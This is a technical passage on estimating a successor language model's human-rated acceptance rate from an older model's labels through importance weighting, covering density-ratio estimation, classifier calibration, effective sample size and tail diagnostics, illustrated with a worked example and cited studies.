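Guessing between two models is right half the time. An accuracy of 97.2% in telling them apart implies that the largest weight is at least 18, and 99.9% implies that it is at least about 500. For two sizes of Qwen2.5, the minimum is between 1.4 and 3.4. The actual weights may be far larger. Sun and colleagues did not compare successive releases of one developer's model, which is the usual case for an evaluator with old labels. The Qwen2.5 results suggest that such models could be either fairly similar or almost perfectly distinguishable, depending on how much the training changed. Sharing training data can also make models harder to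 tell apart. When two base models were trained on the same ChatGPT conversations, accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%.

Much of what identifies a model may have little to do with quality. A simple classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs could tell which of the five chat models wrote a response with 85.5% accuracy, partly from phrases such as "certainly" and "based on". The main classifier's accuracy was still 88.9% after the words in each response were shuffled. Weights computed on the full text depend on all such habits, even though human labels probably don't depend on all of them.

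But not all the differences are superficial. Accuracy was still 91.4% after another model had paraphrased the responses, and 58.1% after it had summarised each one in a paragraph. When only formatting marks were kept, such as bold text and lists, accuracy was 73.1%. Formatting may well influence raters, so an evaluator can't discard it just because it is stylistic.

### A representation that is too coarse

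Suppose the evaluator in the worked example uses a representation that records only the topic of each answer. The two sets of prompts come from the same distribution, so both models write about each topic equally often. Every weight is therefore 1, which makes the mean weight 1 and the effective sample size the full 2,000. The estimate is then the old model's own score, 0.695.

This result contains no information about the successor, even though it is the best possible result by the usual checks. Any model that answered the same prompts on topic would get 0.695, even if all its answers were wrong. All of the covariance between weight and label is within topics, where these weights cannot capture it.

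A response's topic is a little more informative when the prompt leaves the subject open. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) found that the literary output of GPT-OSS, a family of open models from OpenAI, contained almost no fantasy or science fiction, while Meta's Llama models wrote plenty of fantasy. But most prompts in a rating campaign set the topic.

Landesberg and Narayan may have run into the same problem in practice. They compared five versions of a language-model system on 4,961 prompts, using weights that depended only on the score a language-model judge gave each response. These weights raised the effective sample size from under 1% of the sample to over 80%. But the estimates put pairs of systems in the correct order, as determined by GPT-5's ratings rather than people's, only 47% of the time, which is about chance. Landesberg and Narayan attribute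 this to poor coverage, meaning that the logged system rarely wrote the kinds of response typical of the others. The judge's score may also have been too coarse. If all five systems received similar scores, every weight would be near 1 and every estimate would be close to the logged system's result.

An evaluator can look for missing features using existing data. Omitting a feature creates bias only if the feature is more common in one model's outputs than the other's and is also related to the labels among outputs with the same representation. The evaluator can check the first condition by comparing the two models' outputs, and the second by using the old labels. Length meets both conditions in the worked example, so leaving it out is a mistake. Starting with "certainly" might be much more common in one model's outputs but have no effect on acceptance, in which case including it would only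 make the weights more variable.

### Practical choices

Embeddings require the least work. Xiang and colleagues use a public embedding model, bge-m3, then shorten its output by principal component analysis, which keeps the combinations of numbers that vary most across the texts. They acknowledge that this may lose fine detail. The combinations that vary most may not capture what raters care about. For example, changing the answer to a calculation from 42 to 43 can change the label but may hardly change the embedding.

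The choice of embedding can greatly affect the error. In a test that estimated win rates from Chatbot Arena votes, Xiang and colleagues also tried a simple representation based on word frequencies. For GPT-4, switching to this representation changed the error of their method, which combines old labels with language-model judges. The error fell from 0.049 to 0.013 with one way of combining the judges and rose from 0.029 to 0.114 with another. Neither representation was consistently better.

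A short list of features taken from the raters' rubric is easier to check. Length, correctness and refusal are good candidates, because each often affects labels and often changes between models. Four ranges of length, combined with whether the answer is correct and whether it is a refusal, give 16 categories, with an average of 125 of the 2,000 labels in each. Some categories will be much smaller, and the evaluator can merge those with similar ones. Length is easy to measure, but correctness needs an answer key or an automatic judge. If the judge is more lenient towards the successor's style, "correct" will mean different things in the two sets, and the weights will be wrong.

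The evaluator can also use a prediction of the label as a feature, following Gui and Veitch. The evaluator should train the predictor on one part of the labelled set and use it to score only the rest, so that it doesn't repeat labels it has seen. Given Landesberg and Narayan's result, relying on a single score seems unwise. Adding a few features on which the models clearly differ would make the weights less likely to collapse to 1.

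Comparing several representations shows how much the answer depends on the choice. These are the self-normalised estimates for the worked example:

| Representation | Mean weight | Effective sample size | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic only | 1.0 | 2,000 | 0.695 |
| Length only, all document-citing answers long | 1.0 | 913 | 0.770 |
| Short, long or document-citing | 0.9 | 958 | 0.767 |
| The same, with direct openings separate | 0.9 | 642 | 0.850 |

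The standard error is about 0.01 in every row, so the gap between 0.695 and 0.850 is too large to be due to chance. Saito and Joachims choose between representations with a procedure called SLOPE, which starts from the most detailed one and moves to coarser ones as long as their confidence intervals overlap. Here it would keep the most detailed representation, because 0.850 and 0.767 are too far apart for their intervals to overlap. On records from an online fashion shop, weights on item descriptions beat full weights in about 80% of trials when SLOPE chose which parts of the description to use, and did about as well as full weights without SLOPE.

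SLOPE relies on the most detailed representation having little bias. If every candidate representation leaves out whether a response is correct, the estimates may all be similar and still be wrong. The evaluator should also write down the candidates and the rule for choosing between them before seeing any estimates, because otherwise they could pick the score they prefer from a table like this one, where scores range from 0.695 to 0.850.

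## Estimating the weights with a classifier

With a handful of categories, an evaluator can find each weight by counting, as in the worked example. Counting fails on embeddings because almost no two outputs have the same embedding. Estimating p and q separately and dividing one by the other is also unreliable, because densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions and dividing by an estimate can magnify its error (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, *Density Ratio Estimation*, 2010). The same paper reviews methods that estimate the ratio directly. According to *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023), the dominant direct method is to train a classifier to tell the two sets apart and turn its probabilities into weights.

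### From probabilities to weights

Suppose the evaluator pools the n labelled and N unlabelled outputs and draws one at random. Let c(z) be the probability that output z came from the successor. By Bayes' rule,

c(z) = N · q(z) / [N · q(z) + n · p(z)]

Dividing this by 1 − c(z), the probability that the output came from the old model, gives the classifier odds:

c(z) / [1 − c(z)] = (N / n) · q(z) / p(z)

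so w(z) = (n / N) · c(z) / [1 − c(z)]

The factor n/N corrects for the sizes of the two sets. If N is 10,000 in the worked example, the pool contains 600 long answers from the old model and 7,000 from the successor. For a long answer, c is 7,000 / 7,600, or 0.921, and the odds are 11.67. Multiplying the odds by n/N, which is 1/5, gives a weight of 2.333, as before. Because the successor's set is five times as large, an output that both models are equally likely to write has c = 0.833 rather than 0.5.

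Forgetting the factor makes every weight five times too large. This doesn't affect the self-normalised estimate, but the plain estimate becomes 3.45. It is also easy to include the factor when it isn't needed. Some software gives both classes equal total importance during training, and the weight is then c / (1 − c).

The same formula works for labels from several old models. If the evaluator puts all the old models' outputs in one class, the classifier learns the ratio of q to the mixture of those models. Agarwal and colleagues recommend using this mixture as the denominator.

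### The procedure

1. Compute the chosen representation, such as an embedding, for every output in both sets.
2. Divide the prompts at random into five folds, keeping all responses to a prompt in the same fold.
3. Set one fold aside. On most of the remaining prompts, train a regularised classifier, meaning one with a penalty on large coefficients.
4. Use the rest of those prompts to calibrate the classifier's probabilities.
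5. Compute c for the old outputs in the fold set aside, and convert it to weights.
6. Repeat for the other folds, so that each old output gets its weight from a classifier that never saw it.

Logistic regression is a natural choice of classifier. It models the logarithm of the odds as a weighted sum of the features, θ · ψ(z), and picks the coefficients θ that minimise

Σ log(1 + exp(−y · θ · ψ(z))) + λ · ‖θ‖²

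Here y is +1 for the successor's outputs and −1 for the old model's, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty excludes the constant term, a very large λ pushes every weight towards 1 and the estimate towards the old model's score. The evaluator can choose λ by comparing the classifier's loss on held-out outputs across several values.

### Why calibration matters more than accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if, among the outputs to which it gives a probability of 0.99, 99% really are the successor's. Small errors near 1 have large effects on the weights:

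| Classifier's probability c | Odds | Weight (n = 2,000, N = 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 9 | 1.8 |
| 0.990 | 99 | 19.8 |
| 0.995 | 199 | 39.8 |

Raising the classifier's predicted probability from 0.990 to 0.995 roughly doubles the weight, but it does not affect accuracy, because the classifier labels the output "successor" either way. The loss that logistic regression minimises barely changes either. If the right probability is 0.990, predicting 0.995 raises the average loss on such outputs by only 0.002. If the right probability is 0.5, predicting about 0.667, which also doubles the weight, raises the loss by 0.059, about thirty times as much. Training therefore does much less to correct errors in extreme weights than in ordinary ones.

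One common correction, Platt scaling, multiplies the classifier's log-odds by a number a and adds a constant, choosing both to fit held-out outputs. This raises each weight to the power a and multiplies it by a constant. If the classifier is overconfident, a is below 1. Shimodaira's compromise also raises the weights to a power, but Platt scaling fits the power to data. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function. It is more flexible, but if its top step contains no old outputs, c is 1 there and the weight is infinite.

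Neither correction can make up for a shortage of old outputs with high scores. Among 1,000 pooled outputs with true probabilities near 0.99, about 10 should come from the old model, but there could easily be 4 or 16 by chance. The estimated weight would then be about 50 or 12, instead of 19.8. Generating more outputs from the successor would hardly narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of old outputs.

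### Why each output needs a classifier that hasn't seen it

A flexible classifier can memorise which set each training output came from. If the evaluator then applies it to the same outputs, the old ones get values of c near 0 and therefore weights near 0.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, estimates c as the successor's share of the outputs most similar to a given one. If the two models write alike, five of an old output's six nearest neighbours should be the successor's, so c is 5/6 and the weight is 1. If the classifier also counts the old output itself as a neighbour, c falls to 5/7 and the weight falls to 0.5.

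Counting an old output along with its six neighbours shrinks large weights more than small ones, so the estimate moves back towards the old model's score even if we divide by the sum of the weights. For example, where the true weight is 4, 20 of every 21 nearby outputs are the successor's, but counting the old output itself reduces the estimated weight to about 0.9.

Splitting by prompt prevents a subtler version of this mistake. Suppose people rated four old responses to one prompt, and the unlabelled set contains no responses to it. A classifier trained on three of them may learn to associate the prompt with old responses and give the fourth a low c, regardless of the response itself.

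Weights can be near zero even without overfitting. In a simulation with 1,000 labels and a large shift between the models, Xiang and colleagues found that most of the density ratios were close to zero because the models overlapped so little. Cross-fitting, the statistical term for the fold-by-fold procedure, can't change that overlap. Instead of using ratios, their method matches old outputs to new ones with optimal transport.

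### Fitting the ratio directly

Other methods choose the weights without training a classifier. Huang, Smola and colleagues (2006), in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data*, introduced kernel mean matching, which looks for weights that make the average features of the old outputs match those of the successor's. Let Φ(z) be a list of features, z_i the old outputs and z̃_j the successor's. The weights minimise

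‖ (1/n) Σ w_i · Φ(z_i) − (1/N) Σ Φ(z̃_j) ‖²

subject to 0 ≤ w_i ≤ B and a mean weight within ε of 1. The evaluator never has to write out the features, because the calculation needs only a kernel, a function that measures how similar two outputs are. An old output receives a large weight if it resembles many of the successor's outputs and few other old ones.

Matching a short list of averages does not guarantee correct weights. A suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, extends the list to infinitely many averages, and matching them all exactly would recover the true ratio if the evaluator knew both distributions. With finite samples, the results depend on the kernel's width, which determines how close two outputs must be to count as similar. Sugiyama and colleagues note that ordinary cross-validation cannot choose this width, and that the usual rule of setting it to the median distance between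 outputs has no strong justification.

A second method, the Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP), fits a function ŵ(z) instead of separate weights. It makes ŵ(z) · p(z) as close as possible to q(z) in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The unknown densities drop out of the objective, which is to maximise

(1/N) Σ log ŵ(z̃_j), with ŵ ≥ 0 and (1/n) Σ ŵ(z_i) = 1

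The first part raises the weights where the successor writes, and the constraint stops them from rising everywhere.

Least-squares fitting, which Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) present in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, minimises the average squared error of the weights over the old model's outputs. Expanding the square gives

½ · mean of (ŵ − w)² under p = ½ · mean of ŵ² under p − mean of ŵ under q + constant

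The true weight w disappears from the middle term because w(z) · p(z) = q(z). Both remaining means have sample versions, so the evaluator minimises

(1/2n) Σ ŵ(z_i)² − (1/N) Σ ŵ(z̃_j)

plus a penalty on large coefficients. This objective suits the evaluator's purpose well. For labels between 0 and 1, the bias of the plain weighted estimate can't exceed the square root of the mean squared error in the weights.

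The methods can disagree even on the worked example. Suppose each method has one feature per kind of answer and no penalty, and kernel mean matching must keep the mean weight at exactly 1.

| Method | Weight for short answers | Weight for long answers | Mean weight | Self-normalised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier odds | 0.286 | 2.333 | 0.9 | 0.767 |
| Least squares | 0.286 | 2.333 | 0.9 | 0.767 |
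| KLIEP | 0.317 | 2.593 | 1.0 | 0.767 |
| Kernel mean matching | 0.357 | 2.500 | 1.0 | 0.763 |

KLIEP and kernel mean matching require the weights to average 1, so they spread the missing tenth of the successor's output over the short and long answers. Huang and colleagues recommend allowing some slack, on the order of B/√n, because even correct weights rarely average exactly 1 in a sample. In their experiments the slack was nearly 1, so the constraint had little effect.

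*Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2011) shows that existing methods of estimating the ratio are special cases of one framework, in which the choice of divergence determines how much each error in the ratio counts. Sugiyama and colleagues report that, in theory, logistic regression has the lowest variance in large samples, within a broad class of estimators, if its form is correct. They expect the form to be wrong in practice, and in that case they prefer to fit the ratio directly.

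Experiments have not settled the choice for text. *Efficient Direct Density Ratio Estimation for Non-stationarity Adaptation and Outlier Detection* (Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama, 2008) compared the methods on two normal distributions with up to 20 dimensions, whose means differed by one standard deviation in a single dimension. Logistic regression, KLIEP and a simplified version of least squares had similar errors. Kernel mean matching did poorly with the median-distance rule. Simplified least squares was 5 to 10 times faster than logistic regression, including tuning. Embeddings of two language models' outputs are a much harder case, so an evaluator could reasonably start with logistic regression, which is familiar and easy to calibrate, and check the results with least squares.

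### When the two sets barely touch

All these methods learn most from outputs that either model could have written. If there are few such outputs, a classifier can be almost perfectly accurate while its odds are badly wrong. In *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020), Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann call this the density-chasm problem. They found that it typically appears when the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of ln w over the successor's outputs, exceeds about 20 nats. If the successor gives each token of its own responses a probability about 10% higher than the old model does, the divergence reaches roughly 20 nats for 200-token responses. A good representation lowers the divergence by discarding differences that don't affect the labels.

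Rhodes and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a very narrow and a very wide normal distribution. Their classifier had the correct form and only one unknown parameter, but with 10,000 samples its estimate was still far from the truth. The error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially, so collecting more outputs is an inefficient way to fix the problem.

Their solution is to divide the gap into smaller steps. With two intermediate distributions, m₁ and m₂, the ratio becomes a product:

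q(z) / p(z) = [q(z) / m₁(z)] · [m₁(z) / m₂(z)] · [m₂(z) / p(z)]

The method is called telescoping because the intermediate terms cancel when the ratios are multiplied. To learn a weight of 1,000 directly from two sets of equal size, a classifier must output 0.999. If the weight is split into three ratios of 10, each with its own classifier, each classifier only has to output 0.909, where calibration is easier.

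To create an intermediate set, the evaluator can pair embeddings from the two models at random and blend each pair:

√(1 − α²) · successor's embedding + α · old model's embedding

As α rises from 0 to 1, the blended set changes gradually from the successor's set to the old model's. The blends need not correspond to any real text. The evaluator trains a classifier on each pair of neighbouring sets, then multiplies the classifiers' estimated ratios at each old output. In the experiment with two normal distributions, this method recovered the true ratio almost exactly from the same 10,000 samples.

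Telescoping multiplies several estimated ratios, so their errors can compound. If each of three ratios is 20% too high, their product is 73% too high. The evaluator also applies every classifier to the old outputs, so the classifiers must work on inputs unlike those they trained on. Rhodes and colleagues saw no harm from this in their experiments but thought it needed further study. *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* describes a later version with infinitely many intermediate steps. It also proposes multinomial logistic regression, which uses one classifier to choose among several distributions.

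A better estimate of the ratio also doesn't make up for missing labels. At 20 nats, a typical output of the successor is e²⁰ (nearly 500 million) times more likely to come from it than from the old model, so a set of 2,000 labels would almost certainly contain no such outputs. Rhodes and colleagues used telescoping for problems that need no human labels, such as measuring the dependence between variables. Telescoping is most likely to help an evaluator when overlap is weak but the labelled set still contains some of the outputs with large weights.

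The method cannot handle the document-citing answers in the worked example because they have no true ratio. This differs from the density chasm, which is a problem of weak overlap, as Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*. Blended embeddings could give the document-citing answers a smooth, finite ratio, but people would still have rated none of them.

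### How accurate the weights must be

Adil and Błasiok study how errors in the ratio affect the estimated mean. They consider weights that equal the ratio of two approximate distributions, q̂ and p̂, and never exceed a limit B. Apart from a small share of outputs that the limit excludes, the bias for labels between −1 and 1 is at most

B · distance(p, p̂) + distance(q, q̂)

The distance here is the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions. Errors in estimating the old model's distribution can therefore matter B times as much as errors in estimating the successor's. With weights up to B = 10, an evaluator who wants an error of about 0.02 needs p̂ to be within 0.002 of p, but q̂ only within 0.02 of q. This is a reason to train the classifier on every available old output, including unlabelled ones.

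Given such a ratio, they prove that on the order of B²/ε² labels are enough for an error of about ε if the evaluator gives zero weight to any output whose estimated weight exceeds B. This result requires that at most a share ε of the successor's outputs have true weights above B/4. They also prove that if a share 2ε of the successor's outputs have weights above B, no method can guarantee an error of ε with fewer than about B/ε labels, even if it knows both distributions exactly. For B = 10 and ε = 0.02, these expressions give 250,000 and 500. The theorems leave out constant factors, so these figures indicate only how far apart the sufficient and necessary numbers of labels are.

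A classifier with low enough loss can provide the accuracy this result requires. Adil and Błasiok show that any classifier's odds are the exact ratio of some pair of distributions q̂ and p̂. The combined Kullback–Leibler divergence of the true distributions from this pair is at most the classifier's regret, which is its average loss minus the lowest possible average loss. But to guarantee that p̂ is within 0.002 of p, the regret must be no more than 0.000002, and an evaluator can't measure regret directly because the lowest possible loss is unknown.

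They also give what they describe as the first theoretical analysis of logistic regression for this purpose. The analysis assumes that the logarithm of the ratio is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The number of outputs their general theorem requires grows as 1/ε⁸, where ε is the permitted error, so halving ε requires 256 times as many outputs. For normal distributions that differ only in their means, it requires only four times as many. These guarantees cover every bounded label function, however complicated. Human labels are probably easier, since errors in the weights cause bias only when they are related to the labels. But the theory doesn't guarantee that weights from 2,000 labelled outputs and an embedding are accurate enough, so the evaluator has to check them.

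### Checks that need no labels

The first check is the mean weight over the old outputs, which should be close to 1. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the weights divided by √n, or about 0.02 in the worked example, so the mean of 0.9 is too low to be due to chance. Overfitting, poor calibration and missing support can all cause a low mean, and here the cause is missing support. A mean near 5 would suggest that the evaluator forgot the factor n/N. The check is uninformative for KLIEP and for kernel mean matching with a tight constraint, because these methods force the mean to be close to 1.

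Averaging 1/w over the successor's outputs helps to separate these causes. This average should equal the share of the old model's output that the successor could also write. In the worked example it is 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.7 × 0.429 + 0.1 × 0 = 1. The successor could therefore write everything the old model wrote, but some of its own outputs are ones the old model could not write, which points to missing support. A badly calibrated classifier would often make both averages wrong.

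The reweighting identity holds for any function of an output, not just the human label. The evaluator can therefore test it on features that are measurable in both sets. For a feature h, such as length or whether the answer is a refusal, these two averages should agree:

Σ w_i · h(z_i) / Σ w_i and (1/N) Σ h(z̃_j)

Suppose refusals make up 5% of the old outputs after weighting but only 2% of the successor's outputs. With an effective sample size of 958, the weighted share has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. If people accepted 10% of refusals and 80% of other answers, the gap would make the estimate of the successor's acceptance rate about 0.03 × 0.70 = 0.021 too low.

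Comparing the share of answers in each of several length ranges is more informative than comparing average lengths, because a mixture of very short and very long answers can have the same average as a set of medium ones. In the worked example, long answers make up 77.8% of the weighted old outputs but 70% of the successor's. The difference disappears when the evaluator leaves out the document-citing answers, so the weights are right for the part of the output that the labels cover.

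Topic is also a useful check because, if both sets of prompts come from the same distribution, correct weights shouldn't change the mix of prompt topics. If programming questions make up 20% of both sets but 27% of the old outputs after weighting, the classifier may be recognising particular prompts, or a few programming answers may have received very large weights by chance.

The most demanding test of the weights uses features that the classifier didn't use, because many methods match the features they use almost automatically. Combinations of features also need checking, since the weighted outputs might have the right shares of refusals and long answers but far too many long refusals. A new classifier can detect such differences if it is trained to distinguish the weighted old outputs from the successor's. If it beats chance on held-out prompts, the two sets of outputs still differ in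 some way that the weights didn't correct.

When a check fails, the evaluator can add a feature, change the penalty or recalibrate, then recompute the weights. These steps don't use the human labels, so the evaluator can repeat them as often as necessary, provided the labels stay hidden until the weights are final.

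## How many labels are left after weighting

Even with correct weights, the estimate can be imprecise, because most of the result may depend on a few heavily weighted labels. The effective sample size (ESS) measures this loss of precision and is derived from the variance of a weighted mean.

### Deriving the effective sample size

Treat the weights as fixed, and suppose the labels are independent and all have the same variance σ². Multiplying a label by w_i multiplies its variance by w_i², so the variance of the self-normalised estimate, Σ w_i · g_i / Σ w_i, is

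σ² · Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)²

The average of m equally weighted labels has variance σ² / m. The two variances are equal when

m = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

This is the effective sample size (ESS), often named after the survey statistician Leslie Kish. It equals n if all the weights are equal and 1 if a single label has all the weight. In the worked example, the weights add up to 1,800 and their squares to 3,381, so the ESS is 1,800² / 3,381 = 958.

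As n grows, ESS / n approaches the squared mean of w divided by the mean of w², both under p. With full overlap, the mean weight is 1 and the mean of w² is 1 plus the variance of the weights. That variance is the chi-square divergence between the two models, χ² = Σ (q(z) − p(z))² / p(z), so

ESS / n → 1 / (1 + χ²)

For bounded labels, such as acceptable or unacceptable, *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that a sample much larger than 1 + χ² guarantees an accurate estimate. A sample is that large when its large-sample ESS is well above 1.

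### What a classifier's accuracy implies

The accuracy of a classifier that tells the two models' outputs apart gives a rough idea of how many labels will be left. Suppose the old model's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution in embedding space, and the successor's follow the same distribution with its centre shifted by δ standard deviations. Given equal numbers of outputs from each model, the best possible classifier puts its boundary halfway between the centres and is right Φ(δ/2) of the time, where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

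If x is an output's position along the line from the old centre to the new one, its weight is exp(δx − δ²/2). The mean of the squared weight under p is exp(δ²), so the share of labels left is exp(−δ²).

| Best classifier's accuracy | Distance δ | Share left | Labels left of 2,000 | Most that any two distributions could leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 77% | 1,550 | 1,720 |
| 70% | 1.05 | 33% | 670 | 1,220 |
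| 80% | 1.68 | 5.9% | 118 | 800 |
| 90% | 2.56 | 0.14% | 3 | 400 |

Real embeddings are not Gaussian, so the fourth column gives only orders of magnitude. The last column holds for distributions of any shape. If the best classifier has accuracy a, the successor gives some set of outputs 2a − 1 more probability than the old model does. Recording only whether an output is in that set can't increase χ², so the full χ² is at least the smallest value that fits this gap. The share of labels left is therefore at most 1 / (1 + 4(2a − 1)²) for accuracies up to 75%, and at most 2(1 − a) above that.

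In the worked example, the Gaussian formula greatly underestimates the number of labels left. Without the document-citing answers, a classifier that uses only length would be right 74% of the time. The formula then gives about 390 labels and the upper limit is 1,045, while the actual figure is 958. The estimate is too low because Gaussian weights are unbounded, whereas no weight here exceeds 2.6 even after rescaling to a mean of 1.

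Sun and colleagues' classifier told two sizes of Qwen2.5 apart with 63.1% to 85.5% accuracy. Out of 2,000 labels, the Gaussian formula leaves about 1,280 at the lower accuracy and about 23 at the higher. A trained classifier may be less accurate than the best possible one, in which case the table overstates how many labels are left.

### Why weights on the full text collapse

At 0.1 nats per token, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models reaches 20 nats over a 200-token response. Even exact weights would then be of little use. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) show in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that the number of samples needed is roughly the exponential of this divergence, which here is exp(20), or about 5 × 10⁸.

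Their theorem requires full overlap. Let L be the divergence, which is the average of ln w over the successor's outputs, and let P be a probability over those outputs. For labels between 0 and 1, and any t ≥ 0, a sample of n = exp(L + t) gives the plain weighted estimate an average absolute error of at most

exp(−t/4) + 2 · √P(ln w > L + t/2)

With a smaller sample of n = exp(L − t), the mean weight is likely to fall short of its true value of 1. For any ε between 0 and 1,

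P(mean weight ≥ 1 − ε) ≤ exp(−t/2) + P(ln w ≤ L − t/2) / (1 − ε)

where the probability on the left is over samples of old outputs. The two results pin down the required sample size only if ln w varies little compared with L. If its typical variation is s, the theorem places the threshold between exp(L) divided by a few factors of exp(s) and exp(L) multiplied by a few.

Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for the self-normalised estimate. To show that a small sample can fail, they use a label that is 1 only for outputs with unusually low weights. Few of the successor's outputs would be labelled 1, but a small sample is very likely to contain only outputs labelled 1, which makes the estimate exactly 1.

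Suppose ln w is normally distributed over the successor's outputs with a mean of 20. Its standard deviation must then be √40, or about 6.3, for the mean weight under p to be 1. With 2,000 labels, or about exp(7.6), t is 20 − 7.6 = 12.4. By the second result, the mean weight of those labels has at most a 33% chance of reaching even 0.5.

In this case even exp(20) labels are too few, because half of the successor's outputs have weights above that number. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for an estimate to converge over a sequence of increasingly hard problems. For the mean weight, the estimate converges to 1 if and only if w/n converges to zero in probability for outputs drawn from the successor. With 2,000 labels, 97.5% of the successor's outputs have weights above n. Reducing that share to 2.5% would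 take about 10¹⁴ labels.

Errors in the log-probabilities reduce the ESS further. Landesberg and Narayan computed full-text weights for a copy of the logged model. Every weight should have been 1, but the ESS was 26% of the sample. If the errors in ln w are normal with standard deviation s, the ESS is a fraction exp(−s²) of the sample, so s = 1.16 over a whole response would produce that loss.

Coarser representations avoid most of this. For the covered part of the successor's output in the worked example, the divergence is only 0.49 nats. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) proposes an alternative ESS, which is n divided by the exponential of the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the normalised weights from equal weights. Here that is 2,000 / exp(0.49), or about 1,230. This ESS is never lower than Kish's, because large weights reduce it less, so evaluators should say which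 one they report.

### What the effective sample size misses

The formula uses only the weights in the sample, so it doesn't account for a large weight that has not yet appeared. In the earlier example, the old model writes one output once in ten thousand times and the successor writes it once in ten, which gives that output a weight of 1,000. All other outputs have a weight of 0.9. A set of 2,000 labels has an 82% chance of not including the high-weight output, in which case the ESS is the full 2,000. If the output appears once, the ESS drops to about 8.

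Chatterjee and Diaconis demonstrate the same problem with an estimated standard error. They repeatedly simulated 100 tosses of a fair coin and reweighted the head counts to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They then estimated the mean weight, which is known to be 1. The estimated standard error stayed fairly small throughout a million draws, which made the estimates look more accurate than they were. They also prove that, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably fall below it by some sample size that is the same for every pair of distributions. Their upper bound on that sample size is astronomically large, so this is more an objection in principle than a practical prediction, and they have no proof for self-normalised versions.

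The formula also doesn't use the labels. In large samples, the variance of the self-normalised estimate is the mean of w · (g − μ)² under q, divided by n, where μ is the successor's true score. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the usual derivation replaces the mean of this product with the mean of w times the mean of (g − μ)². That is correct only if the weights are uncorrelated with the labels' squared distances from μ.

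The replacement does little harm in the worked example, where the standard error is 0.0131 with the labels taken into account and 0.0137 according to the ESS. But Elvira and colleagues found that the formula always overstated the true ESS in a test that estimated the mean of a Gaussian from samples of another Gaussian, and by more as the centres moved apart. In large samples it overstates the ESS by a factor of 1 + δ². At the distance that corresponds to 80% accuracy, the 118 labels in the table would be worth about 31. The formula could overstate the ESS in a similar way if the label rises steadily from the old cloud to the new one.

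The formula can also underestimate the true ESS. When the sampled distribution was wider than the target, the true ESS was sometimes larger than the number of samples, but the formula can never give a value that high. A low ESS from the formula is therefore a reason to examine the estimate more closely, but doesn't prove that it is wrong.

Rare outcomes are hard to estimate even with equal weights. Elvira and colleagues consider two identical distributions, for which the ESS is always n, and show that the relative error in an event's estimated probability grows without limit as the event becomes rarer. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, 2,000 labels from identical models include about two harmful answers, and the standard error of the estimated rate is 71% of the rate.

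The formula doesn't account for dependence between labels either. If people rated ten responses to each of 200 prompts, the 2,000 labels may contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. To allow for this, the evaluator can bootstrap by prompt, which means resampling whole prompts with all their labels and measuring how much the estimate varies.

The ESS also does not detect missing support. In the worked example, it is 958 even though a tenth of the successor's outputs have no labels. Only the mean weight, which is 0.9 instead of 1, shows the gap.

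The evaluator can get a better warning by averaging the weights over the successor's outputs. With full overlap, this average equals the mean of w² under p, or 1 + χ². For the output that the old model writes once in ten thousand times, the average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1,000, or about 101. Dividing 2,000 by 101 gives an ESS of about 20, even if the labelled set contains none of these outputs. In the worked example, the document-citing answers make the average infinite, so the ESS is zero. But weights for such outputs are the hardest to estimate, and a classifier may set them far too low.

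### Checking the tail of the weights

Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking what share of the total weight belongs to the largest weight. They treat the sample as large enough if this share, averaged over repeated samples, is below a threshold such as 1%. In the worked example, the largest share is 2.333 / 1,800, or 0.13%. Chatterjee and Diaconis acknowledge that the check fails if one rare kind of output has a huge weight and all other outputs have the same small weight.

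A more informative check is to estimate how heavy the tail of the weights is. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights. The number of weights used is the smaller of 0.2n and 3√n, rounded down, which is 134 for 2,000 labels. The fitted shape parameter, k̂, is higher when the tail is heavier. If the true k is positive, the weights have finite moments only up to order 1/k. Their variance is therefore finite if k is below 0.5, while a k between 0.5 and 1 means that they have a finite mean but infinite variance.

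Vehtari and colleagues recommend a warning if

k̂ > min(1 − 1 / log₁₀(n), 0.7)

The threshold is 0.5 for 100 labels, 0.63 for 500 and about 0.7 for 2,000 or more. When k is above 0.5, the error of the plain weighted estimate shrinks in proportion to n^(k − 1) instead of n^(−1/2). Halving the error takes four times as many labels when k is below 0.5, about ten times as many when k is 0.7, and about a thousand times as many when k is 0.9.

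k̂ can also indicate a problem when the variance of the weights is finite. Weights between two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance have finite variance however far apart the distributions are, but they are useless in practice once a classifier can tell the two apart with 90% accuracy. Vehtari and colleagues report that k̂ can identify such cases in high dimensions, because a finite sample of the weights looks as if it came from a distribution with a much heavier tail.

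This check extrapolates from the large weights in the sample to larger ones that are missing, which the ESS can't do. It works only if the tail of the weights is reasonably smooth. The worked example has only two different weights, so there is no tail to fit, and k̂ would not detect the problem with the document-citing answers. The check is most useful for weights computed from embeddings or full texts.

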